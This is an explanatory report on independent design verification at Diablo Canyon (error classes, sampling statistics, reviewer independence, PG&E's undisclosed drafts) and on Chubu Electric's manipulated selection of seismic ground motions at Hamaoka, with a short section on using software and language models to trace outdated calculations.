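The distinction between A and B matters most to the plant's owner, because class A requires construction work and class B only more analysis. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an engineer who wants to avoid construction can keep refining a model until the load falls below 100 kN, and then stop. The more detailed model may well be right, since first estimates are often deliberately pessimistic. But a verifier has to check the new assumptions as carefully as the old ones, particularly if each refinement lowers the load. At Diablo Canyon, the verifiers often labelled an error "A/B" until PG&E had done enough analysis to show which it was.

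Superseded assumptions can fall into any of these classes. The verifiers put the raceway supports in class A. They put the annunciator cabinet's old spectra in class C because a separate analysis using the correct spectra showed that the cabinet stayed within its limits. (Another file, on a wrong assumption about the cabinet's stiffness, was more serious.) The class therefore depends on an error's effect on the plant, not its cause, so the number of class A errors can't measure how well PG&E controlled its documents.

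### The results by June 1983

The verifiers had opened 321 files by 30 June 1983, and the NRC's staff reported on them that August.

| Outcome | Files |
| --- | --- |
| Finding, mostly class A or B errors | 25 |
| Combined with a finding on a similar subject | 47 |
| Observation, meaning a less serious error or a departure from procedure | 137 |
| Concern that proved invalid or inappropriate | 108 |
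| Not yet classified | 4 |

No file ended up in class D. Cloud's engineers opened 212 of the files, about two-thirds, which reflects how many of the problems were in the seismic work.

The 25 findings varied widely in scope, so they do not correspond to 25 separate mistakes. One concerned missing records of an inspection of the reactor's coolant pipes, while another covered the entire re-evaluation of the containment. Once PG&E had decided to reanalyse a building, the verifiers merged their separate files on it into one. Sixteen findings concerned seismic design, including that of the auxiliary, turbine and fuel-handling buildings. Eight concerned other aspects of the design, such as the separation of electrical circuits, and one came from an audit of construction. PG&E and the verifiers had completely finished with only seven of the findings.

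PG&E had to modify the annulus steelwork and the upper structures of the turbine and fuel-handling buildings, strengthen or move numerous pipe supports, and brace cable trays and equipment cabinets. In one of the non-seismic findings, Stone & Webster discovered that the design pressure of the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators in an emergency, was too low for some operating conditions. PG&E recalculated the pressure and replaced 42 valves.

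In a 19 August update to Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983), the programme's manager reported files on two new concerns. One was an excessive load on an anchor bolt for a ventilation support, and the other was a possible problem with the design spectra for the interior of the containment. Neither undermines the programme, since checkers should find problems while work is in progress, but the June total includes only the concerns raised by then.

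### Widening the search

The original plan was to check a sample and add more samples if the first showed a fault that might be general. Stone & Webster followed this plan for non-seismic systems. Its engineers examined the auxiliary feedwater system, the control room's ventilation and the main electrical supply for safety equipment. The feedwater pressure error suggested that PG&E might have chosen design pressures badly elsewhere, so they checked the design pressures in other systems. They identified four such general concerns, and the quality assurance audit added a fifth.

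The seismic sample contained too many faults for the verifiers to keep sampling the old work. During 1982, PG&E expanded its own programme to cover the seismic design of all safety-related structures, systems and components, and the verifiers began sampling the new work instead. The NRC's staff called the result "tantamount to an original design program".

Denison (1982), in *IDVP Verification Program for PGandE Corrective Action*, set out three ways to check this new work:

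- Where PG&E was reanalysing an entire structure, the verifiers would check the new analysis.
- Where PG&E was reviewing old calculations and redoing only the deficient ones, they would sample both the redone calculations and those PG&E had accepted.
- Where PG&E relied on a sample of its own, they would also examine whether that sample was valid.

The reviewers would choose items from lists of completed work. They would choose at least one item from each category only after PG&E had finished the whole category. This made it harder for PG&E to take extra care over the calculations it expected them to examine. By October 1983, they had reviewed about 200 packages of calculations in detail, and Cloud's firm alone had sent PG&E almost 1,200 written requests for information.

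#### Why the 1978 dividing line disappeared

The first phase of the programme covered work done by seismic contractors before June 1978. The second covered later contracts, non-seismic contracts and PG&E's internal design work. This division made sense only if PG&E's control of its design had been reliably better after 1978, and by the autumn of 1982 the NRC no longer considered the distinction valid.

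The date on a calculation doesn't show how old its inputs are. Blume issued its last analysis of the auxiliary building in October 1979, after the dividing line between the two phases, but used building properties from 1971. PG&E was also redoing the seismic work regardless of its date, so the order of the phases no longer mattered. The verifiers found it more useful to separate seismic from non-seismic work, and the Commission replaced the two-phase timetable with three licensing steps for loading fuel, running at low power, and running at full power.

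### How much a sample can show

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of a large set of calculations, and an engineer picks n of them at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one faulty calculation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the calculations contain a fault, an engineer who checks a random sample of 20 and recognises every fault in it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. If the engineer recognises only four out of five faults, the chance falls to about 56%.

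The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an engineer checks 30 randomly chosen calculations and finds no superseded assumptions, the engineer can be 95% confident that no more than about 9.5% of the plant's calculations contain one. Lowering that limit to below 1% would take 299 checks with no superseded assumptions found. Even then, a plant with 4,000 calculations could have nearly 40 faulty ones.

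The chance of success also depends on how faults cluster, because sampling finds a widespread failure of communication more reliably than an isolated slip. In the earlier example, 200 documents depended on the old earthquake and an average of four were stale. A random sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of including at least one of four stale documents. If one team never heard about the new spectrum and left all 20 of its documents out of date, that chance rises to 89%.

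An engineer who knows which documents are most likely to be faulty can do much better than random sampling. Suppose 10 of the 200 documents are faulty, and all 10 are among the 40 that passed between two companies. A random sample of 20 from the full set has a 66% chance of including at least one faulty document, while drawing all 20 from those 40 raises the chance above 99.9%. But if the faulty documents are among the other 160, the targeted sample will find none of them, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the result that the guess was wrong.

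### The dispute over the samples

The intervenors, opponents who had joined the licensing case, argued that the verifiers lacked "statistically valid samples" from which to draw conclusions. They also complained that the samples did not include every design activity or every group involved, and that the verifiers had only checked the inputs to PG&E's models instead of verifying the analyses independently.

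The verifiers replied that they had chosen the samples by engineering judgement, based on their experience of similar reactors. They picked the three non-seismic systems because different PG&E groups had designed them and because each involved several handovers. Auxiliary feedwater systems also often appear in the most likely accident sequences in risk studies. They answered the complaint about inputs by saying that detailed review and independent calculation were recognised ways to verify a design, and that they had used both.

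A witness for PG&E tried to express the verifiers' confidence as a probability. The argument concerned the part of the design that the second phase covered, and whether it contained an error serious enough to endanger the public. It used Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence should change a probability. If the initial probability of one serious error is q, and the checkers would miss that error with probability m, the probability after a clean check is

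qm / (qm + 1 − q)

PG&E's project team supplied an initial probability of 0.001. The witness then considered several ways to interpret the sample.

| Interpretation of the evidence | Chance of missing the error | Probability of a serious error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verifiers checked 3 of 10 systems | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| They checked 911 of 3,968 design elements | 0.77 | 0.00077 |
| They checked the elements most likely to contain the error | 0.15 | 0.00015 |

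A further adjustment for the quality of the work in the sample reduced the last figure to 0.00003. The project team had also supplied the 0.15 and the adjustment.

The mathematics is correct, but most of the confidence in the result came from the people whose work was under review. Someone who began with a 30% probability of a serious error would still put it at 23% after a clean check of three systems out of ten. With the project team's more favourable figures for the sample, the same starting probability would fall to about 1.3%, which is still more than 400 times the witness's answer. The witness did tell the judges that they would have to use their own starting probability, and presented the team's figures as expert opinion. The witness also argued that the sample should, if anything, overstate the error rate, because the verifiers had deliberately looked where they expected errors.

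The intervenors were right that a hand-picked sample can't support a statistical limit on errors in the unchecked work. This mattered little for the seismic design, where four of the ten piping analyses failed. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, that result would have been consistent with an error rate from about 12% to 74%, and PG&E needed to redo the work at either end of that range. The objection was stronger for the non-seismic design, where the verifiers found fewer problems and used that result to justify stopping. Also checking a random sample of the remaining elements would have tested whether the verifiers had overlooked an area when they chose the systems, though it would not have been enough to rule out a single serious error.

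In March 1984, the NRC's licensing appeal board ruled that the verification efforts gave adequate confidence in the design of Unit 1. It did not require a random sample.

### Current tools for tracing changes

Requirements-management software now routinely does much of the tracing that the Diablo Canyon engineers did by hand. An engineer enters each requirement, calculation and test as a separate record and links it to the records it depends on. When someone revises the design earthquake, the software marks the links from it as suspect until somebody has reviewed each one. Similar software exists for diagrams of safety arguments. These tools would have helped with the spectra that Blume replaced in June 1977, provided that someone had linked every calculation to the curve it used, because the software can't trace a dependence that nobody entered.

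Language models can help find these unrecorded dependences. Current models can read scanned reports and tables, so an engineer can use one to extract the earthquake, drawing number and revision used in each calculation and compare them with the current list. An engineer can also use a model to look for unstated assumptions in a safety argument, or for evidence that doesn't support its claim. Models can easily produce plausible answers that are wrong, so the tool's value depends on how many outdated files it misses and how many valid ones it flags.

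Suppose an archive contains 10,000 files, of which 100 are stale, and a tool flags 95% of the stale files and 3% of the others. Engineers then have only 392 flagged files to read, about a quarter of which are stale. But five stale files remain among the 9,608 that the tool did not flag, and a random check of 300 of those files has only about a 15% chance of finding at least one stale file.

A better way to measure the tool's miss rate is to plant errors. A tester could put outdated spectra into 60 copies of real calculations and count how many the tool catches. If it catches all 60, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is just under 5%, by the same formula as before. That bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. A tool that compares revision numbers might catch every outdated spectrum but miss a sketch of Unit 2 labeled as Unit 1, so the tester should also plant errors of that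 kind. The Diablo Canyon files would supply plenty of real examples.

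## What makes a verification independent

An independent verification is a check by people who did not do the work, do not depend on its outcome and can reach their own technical judgement. At Diablo Canyon, PG&E proposed the firms that would check its design and held most of the records they needed. Robert L. Cloud, the consultant who began the review, gave the company three drafts of his first report before the NRC saw it. The NRC heard about the drafts from two congressmen, opened an investigation, and then had to define "independent".

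### Four kinds of independence

Reviewers are financially independent if their income doesn't depend on what they conclude. Owning shares in the company is an obvious conflict, but the hope of more work is harder to deal with. PG&E hired Cloud's firm under an oral contract in late September 1981 and sent it a written one on 1 December, less than two weeks after passing the firm's report to the NRC. The timing doesn't show that the findings affected the contract, but a consultant in this position knows that the client reading the report will also decide on the next job. A declaration of shareholdings won't reveal this incentive.

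Organisational independence depends on who can direct the reviewers, narrow their task or hold back their report. Cloud ran his own company, but James Rocca, PG&E's chief of mechanical and nuclear engineering, managed his contract. Rocca's department held some of the files that Cloud's engineers were searching. The contract barred Cloud from disclosing information about the work to third parties without PG&E's permission. A PG&E vice president said this was a standard clause and had never applied to regulators. The contract also called Cloud an "independent contractor", which meant only that he was not an employee.

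Technically independent reviewers use their own methods and models. If an engineer with no ties to PG&E had checked the annulus steelwork by rerunning the company's five-frame model, they would have reproduced its floor spectra, including the errors from leaving out the connecting beams. Brookhaven found the difference because it modelled the steelwork separately.

The last kind of independence is informational, meaning that the reviewers have their own access to the records. Suppose a reviewer has never worked for PG&E, owns none of its shares and uses a new model of the annulus, but asks PG&E for the drawings. PG&E sends the same sketches it once sent to Blume, which show Unit 2 but are labelled as Unit 1. The reviewer works carefully and confirms Blume's results, although they describe the wrong building.

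Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all use the same records. Suppose a fraction s of the errors are in shared inputs, where none of the reviewers can detect them, and each of n reviewers independently misses any other error with probability m. The fraction of errors that survives is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ

If all reviewers miss the same 10% of errors (s = 0.1) and each independently misses 20% of the rest (m = 0.2), one reviewer leaves 28% of the errors undetected, two leave 13.6% and three leave 10.7%. Adding more reviewers never brings the figure below 10%. One person who checks the drawing against the building on site could find more of the remaining errors than a fourth reviewer at a desk.

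### Three drafts and a meeting

On 9 October 1981, Cloud presented his plan to the NRC under the title "Independent Assessment of Safety-Related Design Issues". A lawyer for the intervenors asked for an independent audit. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's reactor licensing office, replied that he thought Cloud's work would provide one. Nobody at the meeting defined "independent". Denton wanted an interim report before PG&E loaded fuel.

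The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Special Investigation* (1982) reconstructed what happened to that report.

| Date in 1981 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 October | Cloud sends PG&E a first draft. PG&E makes five copies, and its staff write comments in three of them. |
| 26 October | Cloud sends a second draft, and PG&E returns a few comments. |
| 3 November | PG&E and Cloud meet the NRC. |
| 6 November | Cloud sends a third draft. PG&E returns comments in two copies and about nine more by telephone. |
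| 18 November | PG&E gives the NRC a fourth version, dated 12 November. |
| Late November | Congressman Morris Udall tells the NRC that another draft exists. |
| 10 December | Congressman Leon Panetta tells the NRC that PG&E staff had commented on it. |

PG&E therefore already had two drafts when it met the NRC on 3 November. Denton asked whether the NRC would get the same reports from Cloud as PG&E did. George Maneatis, a PG&E senior vice president, answered that the NRC had "just got it", almost as soon as he had. He later explained that he meant Cloud's talk that day. When another NRC official asked about the written report, Cloud said he would turn it in that week or the next. Bruce Norton, PG&E's outside lawyer, added: "It's not a question of reviewing it. We don't have it either."

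Denton asked how PG&E would handle comments on "this draft" and preserve independence. Norton said he resented the implication that Cloud was not independent, and offered to give the NRC the report before PG&E saw it.

Neither Norton nor Maneatis knew about the drafts. At a meeting to prepare for the session, Norton had asked whether the report was done, and someone had said it would take another week or two. But Cloud knew, as did six other people in PG&E's delegation of 26. Four of the six later testified that they either hadn't heard the statements or hadn't found them misleading.

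The other two realised at the time that something was wrong. Rocca said Norton's offer to give the NRC the report first had upset him so much that he tended to forget the earlier remark. He raised the remark on the flight home with a colleague, who thought Norton had not misled anyone, and Rocca then dropped the subject. John Hoch, PG&E's manager of nuclear projects, saw himself as a peripheral participant and assumed someone else would correct any mistake. Norton learned of the drafts on 14 December.

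### What the investigators found

Investigators from the NRC's western regional office began work on 16 December and took testimony under oath from 25 people, 19 from PG&E and six current or former Cloud staff. They discovered second and third early drafts that PG&E had not mentioned when the first came to light. In a closed briefing, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Region V Report on Diablo Canyon* (1982), the regional administrator said he thought the company should have told the NRC.

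PG&E defended its review of the drafts as a check for accuracy. Eight employees, seven of whom had reviewed and commented on the drafts, testified that the aim was to make sure Cloud's work was correct and complete. Managers at both companies said they had circulated drafts this way for years. Donald Brand, PG&E's vice president for engineering, said he had told his chief engineers not to edit or reword the findings. Notes by one of those engineers support this account, but they are weak evidence of how PG&E treated the October drafts because they date from 5 and 6 November, after Denton had raised the question of independence. Brand gave the instruction orally, and the investigators could not establish whether it had reached the people who wrote the comments.

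Some of the comments would have made the report less critical of PG&E. The investigators could see this from the handwritten notes in the margins, and S. Motiwalla, a former Cloud engineer, testified to it. One PG&E employee replied that he had wanted to remove inaccurate statements, whether or not they were adverse.

An example from another employee, Kahler, shows how hard it can be to separate the two motives. Cloud's draft said his engineers had found no design information passed to equipment suppliers for the plant's seawater intake. The next page explained that the only safety-class equipment there was a pump that PG&E had checked itself, so there had been no need to send a supplier anything. Kahler thought the first passage would look very damaging out of context. His concern was reasonable, but Cloud could have addressed it by moving the explanation next to the finding. Deleting the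 finding would also have addressed it, but readers would have known less about what the search had covered.

All five employees who had worked on the drafts with Cloud said nobody had pressed them to accept the comments. One of them, E. T. Denison, had instructions to make a change only if the comment was reasonable and correct, and to obtain any additional information it mentioned. Motiwalla said PG&E's comments had not influenced his findings. His testimony carries more weight than the others' because he had left the firm by then and had just described some comments as attempts to soften the report.

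The second phase of the investigation examined whether the comments had led to unjustified changes. The NRC ordered PG&E and Cloud to list every written comment and every oral one they knew of, along with who made it, whether it had changed the report, and which documents justified the change. The investigators concluded that all but two of the revisions were justified. According to the NRC's *Discussion of Phase I of the Diablo Canyon Report* (1982), the lead investigator, Bobby Faulkenberry, told the commissioners that neither exception was very significant. Cloud's firm had documents to support most of the two revised passages but had not searched far enough to justify the rest. Faulkenberry did not believe that Cloud had been trying to make PG&E look better.

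In April 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked its internal auditor whether the investigators' work had been adequate, according to a 1983 request for documents filed with the agency's *Briefing on an Investigation and a Proposed Enforcement Action* (1981). An NRC index also lists June 1983 draft letters on the same question.

### The Commission's decision

The five commissioners met in private on 5 February 1982 to decide whether PG&E had made a "material false statement". Nunzio Palladino, the chairman, considered it settled that the statement was false, because Norton had conceded that it was factually incorrect. Palladino called a statement material if it could have influenced the NRC's staff, whether or not the speaker knew it was false. He thought this one could have, because Norton made it at a meeting about the verification programme and its independence.

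John Ahearne proposed a higher threshold. He asked whether a statement was deliberately false and, if not, whether the information was significant, and he answered no to both. Consultants routinely shared drafts, the NRC had given little guidance on independence, and the second phase had found no serious distortion of the report. Ahearne said he would have reached a different conclusion if it had found serious distortion. Thomas Roberts agreed that the statement was false but not that it was material.

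Victor Gilinsky recalled an earlier case in which the Commission had fined the owner of the North Anna plant for failing to supply a report that probably would not have changed any decision. Ahearne said he was uncomfortable with that ruling too. Peter Bradford thought the real breakdown was that nobody at PG&E had gone back to Norton to let him correct the record.

Palladino, Gilinsky and Bradford outvoted the other two. They planned to have the staff issue a notice of violation with a public statement, and the dissenters could add their views to the statement. Palladino also wanted PG&E's senior officials to explain how they would prevent a repetition. The NRC removed much of the discussion of a possible penalty from the published transcript. The commissioners planned to consider at their next meeting whether Cloud could remain an independent auditor.

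The majority had the better argument about materiality. As Bradford had pointed out at the December briefing, PG&E had in effect argued that the report was independent because PG&E didn't have it. The false statement therefore concerned the report's independence, which the NRC was trying to judge. Ahearne was right that the comments seem to have done little harm to the report, but nobody at the NRC could have known that in November.

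### The 1982 criteria

Palladino had set out the NRC's criteria four days before the vote, in a letter to Congressmen John Dingell and Richard Ottinger. The NRC's 1983 evaluation of the verification programme reproduces them:

1. The reviewers must be competent, with knowledge and experience of the matters under review. The letter calls this the most important factor.
2. They must be able to give an "objective, dispassionate technical judgement" based only on technical merit.
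3. They must not have been involved in the activities at Diablo Canyon that they would be reviewing.
4. They must have the integrity expected of a reputable firm or individual.

Competence comes first in the test of independence because a reviewer who can't recognise an unrealistic damping value provides no check, however few ties that person has to the company. Most people who know how to analyse a nuclear plant for earthquakes have worked for utilities or their contractors. The third criterion allows for this by ruling out earlier involvement in the work under review, rather than any earlier job in the industry.

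The NRC soon referred to the criteria again. Congressman Don Albosta wrote to the agency that one of his constituents had failed to obtain an audit of the Midland plant in Michigan similar to the one at Diablo Canyon, and he asked it to describe the Diablo Canyon audit. An NRC reply to a letter of the same date as Albosta's refers the reader to the criteria in the Dingell–Ottinger letter.

#### Approving the firms and their staff

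The NRC's staff assessed each firm's financial independence and technical qualifications, and the intervenors and the Governor of California could comment on PG&E's choices. The Commission approved Teledyne as manager of the programme. Cloud's firm kept the seismic work but now reported to Teledyne instead of a PG&E department head. The staff doubted whether the team knew enough about civil structures, so Teledyne brought in two professors, M. J. Holley and J. M. Biggs.

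Each verifier had to complete a statement about potential or apparent conflicts of interest. At the staff's request, Teledyne extended this rule to supervisors and managers, and to ties with Bechtel, which had joined PG&E's project in March 1982. NRC inspectors then compared the statements with résumés and held confidential interviews, asking how managers had told staff to report concerns. They covered more than three-quarters of the employees of Teledyne, Cloud and Reedy and found no management pressure on anyone's technical judgement.

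The inspectors found that several verifiers had worked for Bechtel, including three of Reedy's employees who had done so recently or for a long time. They interviewed those three again, found no continuing financial interest and accepted them. That decision was reasonable for the audits of PG&E's old records, since Bechtel joined the project years after the work they covered. It is less reassuring for the later stages, when the verifiers were checking corrections that Bechtel had helped to make.

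#### Rules on contact

The verifiers couldn't avoid contact with PG&E, because the detailed calculations and drawings were available only from the company and its contractors. Teledyne therefore wrote a procedure for recording contact and revised it several times, partly to meet requirements that Denton set in September 1982. Both sides had to document their dealings in their files. The verifiers had to write a summary of any telephone call in which they gave PG&E substantive information or conclusions. If they planned to do so at a meeting, they had to tell the NRC and the other parties to the licensing case, who could attend.

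NRC staff went to most of these meetings, and representatives of the intervenors and the Governor went to many. The staff sometimes saw PG&E's project team present its views in a way that could look like an attempt to influence the verifiers, but they judged that the verifiers had not been influenced.

On 14 June 1983, PG&E and the verifiers met without NRC staff. Joel Reynolds, the intervenors' lawyer, complained that the meeting had compromised the verifiers' independence. The staff concluded that the project team might have behaved improperly but had not influenced anyone. They relied on explanations from PG&E and the verifiers, whose conduct was in question. Outsiders could use the procedure to detect pressure only if they attended the meetings or had a good record of them.

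### Whether reviewers should share their drafts

The case for sharing a draft is that the company under review knows things the reviewers don't. PG&E's engineers could tell Cloud about a missing file or a pump that they had analysed themselves. A factual mistake in the final report could mislead the regulator or send engineers to repair something that isn't broken. It would also give the company an easy way to discredit the other findings. (AI developers and their outside reviewers have to settle the same question.)

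The opposite approach is to wait for the finished report. Richard DeYoung, the NRC's head of enforcement, told the commissioners in December 1981 that Houston Lighting and Power had done this with a review of its South Texas plant, asking the consultants to send only the final version.

A company that checks a draft report for accuracy can bias it even if every comment is correct, because the company has more reason to point out errors that make it look worse. Suppose a draft contains 20 factual errors, half of which make the company look worse than it should and half better. The company corrects eight of the unfavourable errors and two of the favourable ones. The report is now more accurate, but eight of the ten remaining errors favour the company. This can happen without anyone lying or putting pressure on the reviewers, so PG&E's employees may all have told the truth about their motives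 and still have biased the report.

Gilinsky saw nothing wrong with a company reading a draft as long as it told everyone. Telling everyone would have prevented the false statement on 3 November, but it wouldn't have corrected the bias. Sending the draft to the company, the regulator and the opposing parties at the same time does more to correct the bias, because the opponents have a reason to look for the errors that the company leaves uncorrected.

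The reviewers should also take comments only in writing and publish each one with their response and the document that supports any change. The NRC demanded much the same record from PG&E and Cloud on 30 December 1981, and they had to reconstruct it from memory and marked-up copies. If Cloud had kept such a record from the start, he would probably have noticed that he lacked the documents to support two of his revisions. The company can still correct mistakes under this rule, and readers can see whether it has asked for any other changes.

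Another precaution is to circulate only the factual sections at first. Kahler could then have explained the missing supplier records without seeing what Cloud intended to conclude about them.

The rules for handling drafts need to be in place before the work begins. On 22 December 1981, DeYoung reported that PG&E and Cloud still had not agreed on any, even though the investigation was already under way. Open comment takes longer than a private exchange, and it exposes the reviewers' early mistakes to people who may use them to attack the final report. The delay is usually worth accepting when a licence decision depends on the review.

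## Unreported and selectively reported data: the Hamaoka case

The verifiers at Diablo Canyon could find outdated spectra because PG&E and its contractors had kept them on file. Reviewing is harder when a company withholds results relevant to a safety claim, or submits only the ones that suit it. Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility, did this for years at its Hamaoka nuclear plant. It told the regulator that it had computed 20 possible earthquake motions for each assessment and used the one nearest the average. In many cases its staff had chosen the motion first and then picked 19 others to make it look average.

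### Stale, omitted, selected and fabricated data

| Type | Meaning | Can a reviewer detect it from the submitted file alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale | The data were correct under an earlier specification that has since changed. | Often, if the file gives dates and revision numbers and the reviewer knows the current specification. |
| Omitted | A relevant result exists, but the company did not submit it. | Only if the file mentions the result or leaves a gap, such as a missing run number. |
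| Selected | The results are genuine, but the company chose them for what they show and did not say so. | Rarely. Every number is real and every calculation may be correct. |
| Fabricated | Someone invented or altered a result, or the record of how it came about. | Sometimes, if the forger was careless and the numbers conflict. |

These types overlap, because a company that selects one result from 100 usually omits the other 99. Selection does no harm if the company discloses it. For example, an engineer who submits the most severe of 100 results, and says so, gives the regulator a useful upper estimate. Presenting the mildest result as typical is misleading, even though it was calculated correctly.

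Omissions often come to light through outsiders. The NRC learned of PG&E's undisclosed drafts from two congressmen. (Readers of AI developers' public risk reports have a similar problem when the public version leaves material out.)

A claim that rests on selected data never had the support it appeared to have, so it has not lost validity over time. At Hamaoka, however, a late change to the specification led staff to manipulate the data more aggressively.

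### The rule Chubu described to the regulator

Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where a very large earthquake is expected along the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut down the plant's reactors in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. Stricter safety rules took effect in July 2013. In February 2014, Chubu applied to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for a review of Unit 4, and in June 2015 it applied for a review of Unit 3.

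The company used both response-spectrum and fault-model methods to estimate the design-basis ground motion. The response-spectrum method uses a formula based on past earthquakes to estimate shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. The fault-model method simulates the rupture of a particular fault and calculates the motion that reaches the site. The manipulation involved a fault-model technique that builds up the motion of a large earthquake from those of many small ones. Random numbers determine some details, such as where in each patch of the fault the seismic waves start, so two simulations of the same earthquake produce different ground motions, or "waves".

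At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu said it dealt with this variation by computing 20 waves with different random numbers, converting them to response spectra and averaging the spectra. It said the representative wave was the one with the smallest total difference from the average across two horizontal directions and the vertical.

This is a reasonable way to find a typical wave. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) objects that the method gives only a rough assessment of how well a plant would withstand an earthquake. Many possible waves would be stronger than the average one. But the rule leaves little room for choice, as long as the company computes only 20 waves.

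### What the staff did

The company's own account, Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), describes two other methods.

Staff were using Method 1 by 2012 at the latest. They had many sets of 20 waves computed, for example 100 sets made by combining ten starting values for one random number with ten for another. Each set had its own representative wave under the announced rule, and staff picked the set they wanted.

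Method 2 began in 2018, after the NRA had asked for stricter assumptions. In May of that year, it told Chubu to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which lies close to the site, and to assume that earthquakes there could start at a shallower depth. Chubu moved the upper limit from 8 kilometres to 5 and had to recalculate the ground motion. For these earthquakes, staff used Method 2 when none of the sets from Method 1 gave them a suitable wave:

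1. They put all the waves from all the sets, perhaps 2,000, into a spreadsheet.
2. They kept the waves that stayed within the plant's design spectrum, which came from the response-spectrum method.
3. They chose one of these as the representative wave.
4. They searched the whole pool for 19 others that would put the average closest to the chosen wave.

The fault models should have shown whether the design spectrum was severe enough, but the staff used the spectrum to decide which fault-model results to keep, which ensured that the test would confirm it. For some combined earthquakes, in which an offshore earthquake also sets off a nearby fault, they accepted waves slightly above the spectrum, such as up to 1.1 times its value. Before adopting the chosen wave, they checked it with the people responsible for the seismic design of the equipment and buildings, who would normally be given the ground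 motion and have no say in choosing it.

Chubu had submitted 225 representative waves, one for each assessment. In March 2026, it reported what it had found about these waves in its contractor's reports and similar records.

| How staff had chosen the wave | Assessments |
| --- | --- |
| Method 1 | At least 105 |
| Method 2 | At least 3 |
| Matched to the random numbers of a related earthquake model | 40 |
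| Records did not show | 77 |

Matching the cases had a technical purpose. To find out how a stronger rupture would change the shaking, engineers should keep the random numbers the same so that only the rupture differs.

Staff said in interviews that there were 80 Method 2 cases, but the documents confirmed only three. The other 77 are probably the assessments that the records couldn't settle, since there were also 77 of those. Even a reviewer with the contractor's reports would have had trouble finding most of the Method 2 cases.

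### The selection with invented numbers

Suppose the contractor computes 2,000 waves for one earthquake, and each wave's peak acceleration represents its whole spectrum. The peaks are normally distributed, with a mean of 1,100 gal and a standard deviation of 100 gal. One gal is 1 centimetre per second squared, and 981 gal make 1 g. Staff want a representative wave of 900 gal.

An honest set of 20 would almost always average close to 1,100 gal, because the standard deviation of such an average is only

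100 / √20 ≈ 22 gal

The representative wave would typically be within a few gal of that average.

With Method 1, the staff compute 100 sets and use the one with the lowest average. The lowest of 100 averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or 1,044 gal.

With Method 2, they start from a wave of 900 gal. The pool contains about 315 waves between 800 and 1,000 gal, so suitable companions are easy to find. They take nine waves at 810, 820 and so on up to 890, nine more at 910 to 990, and one extra at 920. The 18 evenly spaced waves average 900, so the average of the full set is

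(900 + 18 × 900 + 920) / 20 = 901 gal

| | Announced rule | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 2,000 waves | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Average of the 20 submitted | About 1,100 | About 1,044 | 901 |
| Representative wave | About 1,100 | About 1,044 | 900 |

A reviewer who receives the 20 waves can recalculate their average and confirm that the 900 gal wave is the closest to it. The difference is 1 gal, which is smaller than in most randomly drawn sets. The chance that 20 randomly drawn waves would average 901 gal or less is below one in a billion billion, but the reviewer can't know that without the pool's average of 1,100 gal.

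The real selection allowed more choice than this example, because a wave's spectrum can be close to the average overall but unusually weak at the frequencies that matter most for a particular pump or building.

### The 1,200 gal estimate

On 29 September 2023, after about nine years of review, the NRA judged the ground motion for Hamaoka broadly appropriate, according to the minutes in Shizuoka Prefecture's *静岡県防災・原子力学術会議 原子力分科会 地震・火山対策分科会 合同会議* (2024). The maximum for the area around Units 1 to 4 was 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 g.

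*浜岡原子力発電所の基準地震動について* (2024), a set of slides Chubu Electric presented to the prefecture, attributes this figure to the response-spectrum method, so it didn't come directly from the manipulated waves. The fault-model waves peaked just below that figure, at 1,173 gal. Kamisawa guesses that staff manipulated the waves to keep them from greatly exceeding 1,200 gal, which fits the way Method 2 worked. If honestly chosen waves had been stronger, Chubu would have had to design the plant for them as well.

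Nobody has published the figure the announced rule would have given, and Chubu said in March 2026 that it did not yet know it. In January, the head of its nuclear division, Tetsuya Toyoda, had conceded that there was probably an intention to keep the ground motion small, as reported in Jiji Press' *浜岡原発、想定地震を過小評価か＝規制委審査に「重大な影響の恐れ」*. A weaker design earthquake could reduce the cost of strengthening the plant and shorten the work. The reactors have stayed shut throughout, so Chubu never ran one based on these assessments.

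### Warnings inside the company and a tip from outside

In August 2018, staff in Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company chose its representative waves. Colleagues later raised doubts about Method 2 and said the documents should describe what the team actually did. Nobody changed the documents. By the time Chubu described its selection rule to the NRA, five months after the first objection, some of its employees knew that the account was incomplete.

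Internal reports followed in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に* says an outside committee later found that Satoru Katsuno, the president at the time, had heard of a plan not to deal with the 2019 report properly. The committee did not find that he had actively approved the plan, but said he should have been more careful.

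Other internal checks failed too. In June 2018, Chubu appointed an experienced specialist from outside the ground-motion team to check its review documents, because the NRA had complained that they repeatedly lacked necessary evidence. But no rule required the person who approved the documents to confirm that the team had dealt with the specialist's comments. The team had no detailed written plan for its work, and the department's quality assurance staff did not insist on one. Much of the seismic design depended on the ground motion, but Chubu had exempted it from the design-control procedure that covered equipment, on the grounds that an earthquake is a premise of the design and not part of it.

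The NRA learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025. It contacted Chubu in May and held four meetings with the company by the end of October. After the first meeting, Chubu staff told the company's president that they could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds. At the fourth, the NRA asked for the contractor's reports and the contracts showing what Chubu had ordered, and wanted to inspect the originals. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance office that the reports revealed Method 1 and that the department had no reasonable explanation.

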